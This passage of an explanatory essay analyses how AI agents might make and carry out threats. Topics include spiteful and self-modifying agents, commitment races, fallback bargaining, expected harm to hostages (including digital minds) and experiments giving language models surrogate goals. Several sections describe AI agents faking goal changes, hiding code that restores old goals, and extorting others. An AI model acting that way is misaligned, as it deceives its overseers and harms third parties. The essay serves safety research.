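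To make agents less spiteful, developers could judge them by their own scores instead of their rank, remove contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filter spiteful examples out of the training data. Rivals might offer worse deals to an agent they know to be less spiteful, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not notice the change or may have already made their commitments.

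These arguments rest mainly on evolutionary theory and human psychology, and there is still little direct evidence about AI. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor describes experiments that train a model to be spiteful in simple games and then check whether it becomes spiteful elsewhere. Taylor is unsure whether results from today's models would hold for much more advanced ones. The group's newer *Model Persona Research Agenda* puts more emphasis on how spitefulness, sadism and a taste for punishment emerge.

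### Agents that change their own goals

An agent might also adopt vengeful values on purpose. Normally it would resist any change to its goals, because its changed self would stop pursuing the old ones. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent can have reason to make such a change when other agents can see it and will treat the agent better because of it. They quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that an agent might add "a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" to its utility function, the complete description of what it cares about.

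Kavka's good leader would need re-education to become vengeful, but an AI might only have to edit a few lines of its own code. After the edit, the agent would want to carry out the threat, and doing so would be a loss only by its old values.

Miller and colleagues show how this could go wrong with two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have given themselves this preference, both get nothing.

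An agent could protect itself by learning to hate giving in to blackmail, but blackmail is hard to define. A barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 isn't a blackmailer, but a negotiator who won't settle for less than $80 might be. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they define blackmail slightly differently.

Other agents would have good reason to doubt that the change was real or permanent, because the agent would do even better by faking it and might hide code that later restored its old goals. An agent that can change itself also has less to fear from a bad reputation, because it could break its word and later make itself visibly trustworthy. Miller and colleagues therefore expect others to rely less on its past behaviour. If they are right, reputation, which is the ransomware gang's reason for carrying out threats, might matter less among such agents, and commitment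 might matter more.

### Whether refusing removes the incentive to threaten

Optimists expect capable agents to discourage threats by showing that they won't give in. But an agent that never gives in suffers the full harm whenever someone threatens it anyway. Some people therefore recommend giving in as often as possible without making threats worthwhile.

In the Chicken game, suppose B holds back if A does, but yields with probability y if A has committed. Committing then earns A an average of y − (1 − y)L, compared with 0.5 for sharing. With L at 4.5, sharing is better for A when y is below about 91%. B can therefore yield 90% of the time and still leave A with an average of 0.45 from committing, slightly less than from sharing. If A makes the threat anyway, B loses 0.45 on average, whereas it would lose 4.5 if it never yielded.

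DiGiovanni calls a version of this the "Fair Policy" and considers misplaced faith in it the most important mistake in the debate. The policy deters only a threatener that takes it into account. B has chosen its policy without waiting to see what A does, so that A can't exploit it. A may, for the same reason, commit without looking at B's policy, hoping that most agents will yield.

Whether a threatener that doesn't look will do badly, as defenders can reply, depends on which other targets it meets. Suppose A can't tell targets apart, and one in five always yields while the rest yield nine times out of ten. Committing earns A 1 from those that always yield and 0.45 from the others, an average of 0.56, so threatening everyone beats sharing. This holds as long as more than about one target in eleven always yields. If the other targets never yielded, more than ten in eleven would have to always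 yield for threatening everyone to beat sharing. A target that yields most of the time therefore loses less when deterrence fails than one that never yields, but it is much less protected against threateners that don't look.

The policy would work if all capable agents adopted it and agreed on what is fair. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Agents may have to bargain before they are wise enough to agree. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories could settle on different methods. Updateless reasoning doesn't solve this, because two updateless agents may each refuse to adapt to the other's demand, which returns them to the Chicken game.

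Sincere disagreement about fairness can also leave both sides with nothing. Suppose B thinks that half is fair and A thinks it deserves 60%, and that both get nothing if they don't agree. B has to reject A's demand at least one time in six to keep A from gaining by asking for more than half.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that agents make a series of counteroffers before they fight. Each new offer is worse for the agent making it and slightly worse for the other side too, so neither gains by starting with an unfair demand, and they should usually reach an agreement without war. DiGiovanni objects that an agent that expects its rival to back down may not want to take part, because the rival might become bolder if it knew that the procedure would prevent a war.

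### A fallback for failed bargaining

Agents could also accept that their demands will sometimes clash and agree beforehand on something less destructive than fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out what would happen if each side stuck to its original demand. If both programs then name the same outcome, and it is better for everyone, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. For example, the agents might simulate a war and honour the result without fighting it. Surrogate goals, which *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests in language models, instead divert threats towards something that the target's owner doesn't really care about.

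Such a fallback doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair, but it could encourage them to demand more. In the Chicken formula, if a fallback reduced L to zero, both agents would always commit and never share the prize. They therefore have to bargain as if a real fight would follow, and each must be able to check that the other is doing so. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the existing results assume agents can verify what their counterparts would have done in situations that never arose. This assumption seems demanding even for agents that can read each other's code.

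### How likely it is

None of these researchers gives a numerical probability that advanced agents would carry out refused threats. DiGiovanni expected in 2023 that smart agents would "likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall", partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. In 2026 he thought AIs would probably use fallbacks without special effort by researchers. But he didn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because early AIs or the people directing them might make crude commitments that rule fallbacks out. Kokotajlo doesn't regard disastrous commitments as the default outcome either, and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

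*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argued more confidently that a superintelligence (ASI) would cope with commitment races. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then claimed only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

The danger is probably greatest early on. Clifton and colleagues point out that AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival or build a successor that others can trust. Even an agent that knows how to make itself transparent may delay doing so, because a competitor could pull ahead in the meantime. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that models at the time were mostly poor at reasoning about fallbacks.

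More capable agents may also be harder to understand. If rivals can learn what a very complex system would do only by running computationally demanding simulations of it, they may never be sure whether it is bluffing.

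## How much harm to hostages refused threats imply

Students who threatened each other over $20 carried out 43% of their refused threats, and governments that threatened sanctions carried out between 58% and 79%. These rates don't determine how much harm the threats did, because that also depends on how often agents make threats, how often targets refuse, and how much each execution hurts:

expected harm = encounters × chance of a threat × chance of refusal × execution rate × harm per execution.

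An encounter is any occasion on which one agent could threaten another. The harm per execution is everything the victims lose, including hostages whom the target barely cares about. The share of all threats that threateners carry out is the chance of refusal multiplied by the execution rate. That share was 17% for the students (39% × 43%) and 46% for the governments (79% × 58%, using the lower execution rate).

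These numbers affect one another, so changing only one would be a mistake. Targets who refuse more often discourage threats, and threateners who carry out more of their threats frighten more targets into yielding.

### How refusals affect the number of threats

Alice gains $1,000 if Bob yields and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. If Bob refuses with probability r and Alice carries out a share e of her refused threats, threatening him pays when

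1000(1 − r) > 500re.

Each threat costs Bob 10,000re on average, not counting what he pays when he yields.

| Alice's execution rate | Refusal rate above which threatening doesn't pay | Expected harm per threat at that refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | $6,667 |
| 50% | 80% | $4,000 |
| 10% | 95% | $952 |
| 1% | 99.5% | $100 |

A threatener who rarely carries out threats is hard to deter but does little harm per threat on average. If Bob refuses 60% of the time and Alice presses the button whenever he refuses, the expected harm is $6,000 per threat. If he refuses 90% of the time and she presses it after a tenth of his refusals, the expected harm is $900. Alice gains on average from threatening in both cases.

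If Alice always carries out refused threats, raising Bob's refusal rate from 30% to 60% doubles the harm, but raising it to 70% stops her from making threats, provided she knows about the change. Real threateners differ, so the change would be more gradual. Suppose they all carry out refused threats, at costs spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 (a guess). The expected harm per encounter is then $2,000 if targets refuse 20% of the time, $5,000 at 50%, $2,000 at 80%, and $500 at 95%. The harm is greatest when targets refuse about half the time, because many threats are then carried out but no one is discouraged from making them.

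### How executions affect the number of refusals

Now suppose Alice threatens many targets, and each must pay $1,000 to protect a hostage who would lose $10,000 if she carried out the threat. Some targets care more than others, so the most each would pay to prevent the harm is spread evenly from nothing to $10,000 (another guess). All the targets know Alice's execution rate.

If she carries out 20% of refused threats, only targets who would give up more than $5,000 should pay, so half refuse. If she carries out 50%, a fifth refuse, and if she carries out all of them, a tenth refuse. In each case she carries out 10% of all her threats, and the expected harm to hostages is $1,000 per threat. Going from 20% to 100% therefore doesn't increase the expected harm per threat, but it raises her average profit from $450 to $850 per threat, which gives her more reason to make threats.

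### When the target should yield

If Bob considers only this encounter, he should yield when Alice's execution rate is above 10%. In RAND's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg similarly writes that the threatener must make an apparently irrational act "sufficiently plausible" to the victim.

The more hostages a threat would harm, the less plausible it has to be for Bob to yield. Suppose the button would also harm hostages, and Bob would give up $4,000 to spare each one. The lowest plausibility at which he would yield is the cost of yielding divided by the total loss he wants to prevent. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that yielding may cost far more than the demand if it invites other threats, so the last column adds a guessed $4,000 to the cost of yielding.

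| Hostages | Loss Bob wants to prevent | Yield if the execution rate is above | The same, if yielding also costs $4,000 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | $14,000 | 7.1% | 36% |
| 10 | $50,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | $410,000 | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | $4,010,000 | 0.025% | 0.12% |

With 100 hostages, Bob should pay $1,000 even if Alice carries out only one refused threat in 400. She would probably ask for more. If he thought she carried out 10% of refused threats, he should be willing to pay up to $41,000.

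In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann notes that this is naturally limited because a bigger threat usually takes more resources to carry out, so the threatener risks more for each dollar she demands. The limit would be much weaker if harming the thousandth hostage took almost no resources, as it might if the hostages were software.

### Copies, speed and digital hostages

An AI system that manages people's money and has learned what they value could attract threats against whatever they value most. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a threat to kill people, if the threatening system has the power to do it.

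Developers can also run many copies of an agent at once. If ten copies of Alice each have a button and demand $1,000, paying them all would cost Bob everything he has, so he might as well refuse. If each copy independently carries out 10% of refused threats, there is a 65% chance that at least one presses its button. Baumann calls a situation like this a "threat auction" and tentatively expects it to work badly for the threateners, since each new threat gives the target less reason to pay any of them. But copies that don't know about each other might threaten anyway.

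Copies of one model may also behave alike. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 10% chance of carrying out a refused threat, about 100 will do so. If the copies all behave the same way, with a 10% chance that all of them carry out their threats and a 90% chance that none do, the expected number is still 100, but the harm could be ten times as great. A small test of only one version of the model could easily miss this difference, and fast agents could make many threats before anyone noticed.

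The hostages might also be digital. If software minds could suffer, a threatener could run some on its own computers and threaten to torment them. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, and the threat would work only on a target who cared about them, but the scale could be enormous. Suppose a threatener tormented 1,000 copies of a mind for one day at 100 times human speed, and there was a 10% chance that they could suffer. These numbers are guesses. The copies would live through about 274 years in total, so the expected harm would be about 27 years of torment, assuming that a year of torment is just as bad when a mind lives through it faster.

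Unlike a kidnapper with a single captive, a threatener with digital hostages could torment one copy and keep the rest, so it would lose little leverage by carrying out part of the threat. It would also have trouble proving that it had deleted its copies after payment, just as LockBit had trouble proving that it had deleted stolen files, so targets would have less reason to pay. But the threatener could also claim to hold digital hostages without running any, and such a bluff would harm nobody.

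### Why the harm might be small

Baumann thinks that retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly uncommon in human societies. He imagines giving Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Even if she always carries it out, threatening him becomes unprofitable once he refuses 29% of the time, instead of 67%. But each threat carried out now destroys $13,500 between them. Bob also has to convince Alice that he would spend $1,000 on revenge, although Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

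Shared values could also help protect hostages. If several powerful agents care about the same hostages, they can punish a threatener together, and a threatener who cares about the hostages too would hurt itself by harming them. But persuading more agents to care about digital minds would also give threateners more targets to extort. Baumann isn't sure which effect would be larger.

The execution rate might also be low, if capable agents mostly avoid clashing commitments or drop threats that have failed. The table shows how far apart reasonable guesses can be. Every number in it is a guess or is calculated from one.

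| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters between AI agents in a year | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Chance of a threat | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of refusal | 90% | 60% |
| Execution rate | 5% | 60% |
| Threats carried out in a year | 45 | 36,000 |

The high guess gives 800 times as many threats carried out as the low one. The chance of a threat differs by a factor of 100 between the two guesses and the rate of carrying threats out by a factor of 12, while the refusal rates slightly narrow the gap. Measuring how often agents make threats might therefore reduce the uncertainty more than measuring how often they carry them out. The harm from each threat carried out could vary more than either of these rates, from an embarrassing email to the torment of many minds, so a few extreme cases could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

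### Surrogate goals

One proposal accepts that threateners will sometimes carry out their threats and tries to make the results harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first account in 2017 and named it "surrogate goals".

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent manage his money, and Alice can spend $500 to do $10,000 of harm to Carol. Bob gives the agent a surrogate goal, making it care as much about stopping Alice from burning $500 of her own money as about stopping her from harming Carol. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of being paid and her loss if she carries out the threat are the same as before, but Carol is safe. If the agent refuses 60% of the time and Alice always carries out refused threats, the expected harm to Carol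 falls from $6,000 per threat to zero. Bob still pays $400 per threat on average, because the surrogate goal doesn't reduce ransom payments.

Baumann's example is an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres almost never occur, so the goal shouldn't distract the agent from its other work. He suggests making the agent object more to bigger spheres, so that a threatener who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. The agent could also "fear" something its owner would welcome, so that carrying out the threat would do good, though Baumann considers this version especially fragile.

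He also wants the change to leave threats about as profitable as before. If threats became less profitable, threateners might punish the target for making the change, and they would aim the punishment at what the target really cared about. If threats became more profitable, the change would encourage extortion.

### Four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal

In April 2026, Oesterheld and four colleagues published the first experiments on the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat of the same cost.

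The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the owner. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount. Every scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in.

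They tried four methods.

- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further, so that it answered surrogate threats as it had previously answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, a second asked it to translate that into the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the translation.
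- **Three steps with trained translation:** this was the same, except that they fine-tuned a model to do the translating.

The three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model that made the decision was not shown that the threat was harmless. If it had been, it might have refused more often.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. The order was the same across the models tested. The three-step method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

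To look for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. An agent that took its new goal too literally might campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because it refused more questions, while the other methods had little or no effect on test scores. The researchers concluded that the three-step method was the best overall.

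The researchers name GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and early 2024, and they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers rewrote the basic prompts to make the test meaningful.

These results are encouraging about the target's side of the problem. But the scenarios specified the threat in advance, so the results can't show whether a real threatener would choose to burn money instead of hurting someone.

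### Would a threatener believe it?

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about it. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that she may find this hard to tell, because people usually infer an agent's values from its behaviour, and a good surrogate goal hardly affects behaviour unless someone threatens it. An agent that spent money on preventing harmless fires would convince Alice more easily, but it would be less useful to Bob.

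Threateners may also judge a target by what most agents care about. In a fight, nobody will believe a man who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. A punch might also knock him out, which helps his opponent. Killing a hostage, unlike burning money, can likewise remove a witness or an enemy.

A surrogate goal can attract more threats if the threatener doubts that it is real. Suppose Alice always carries out refused threats and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is only pretending to care and will always refuse. Threatening Carol earns Alice $100 on average if carrying out the threat costs her $500. Threatening to burn money would earn her as much only if she had to burn about $324 or less. Bob could have his agent treat a threat to burn $324 like a threat against Carol, but if the goal was real, Alice would actually make about $206 per threat, so he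 would attract more threats.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* allows for such discounts to compensate threateners for the risk. Alice may also have private information that makes the discount too small. If hurting Carol would really cost her only $200, she will still prefer to threaten Carol.

Baumann hopes that advanced AI will make goals easier to check, perhaps because a threatener could simulate the target or because developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start. Another approach relies on promises that the other side can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives an example in which two sides in a dispute over a seaway play a harmless "token" version of it. A payoff of v becomes 0.6v + 2, so 0 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 4.4. Both sides have the same reasons for each move as in the original dispute, so they should play the same way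 and end up better off. This requires the threatener to take part, and an extortionist may refuse.

A surrogate goal, like a fallback for failed bargaining, could make Bob reckless. If he wanted his agent to refuse every demand, Alice would foresee this and go back to threatening Carol. DiGiovanni suggests that it may help to give the agent the surrogate goal before anyone decides how tough it should be, so that whoever decides still has something to lose.

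### Threateners who ignore the substitute

Some threateners won't notice or understand the surrogate goal. Baumann argues that the target is then no worse off than before, because the agent still cares about its original goal and responds to ordinary threats as it always did. Carol is in as much danger as she would be without the surrogate goal.

That reassurance depends on the agent responding to ordinary threats as it did before. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a tougher version, in which the agent gives in to ordinary threats less often so that threateners have a reason to switch. This could increase the harm to hostages. Suppose a fifth of threateners ignore the surrogate goal and carry out every threat the agent refuses. If the agent still refuses 60% of ordinary threats, and a small discount persuades everyone else to switch, the expected harm to Carol is $1,200 per threat. If the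 agent refuses 90%, the harm is $1,800. The 20% share is a guess, but the tougher version is worse for Carol whenever the discount would have persuaded the same threateners to switch.

If a target refuses, Alice could burn $500 instead of harming the hostage. This could show later targets that she means what she says, and a machine bound to carry out her threats could burn the money just as reliably. If she misread a payment as a refusal, the mistake would hurt only her. But burning money would not replace what a spiteful threatener gets from the hostage's suffering, or what a captor like the Islamic State gained from filmed killings.
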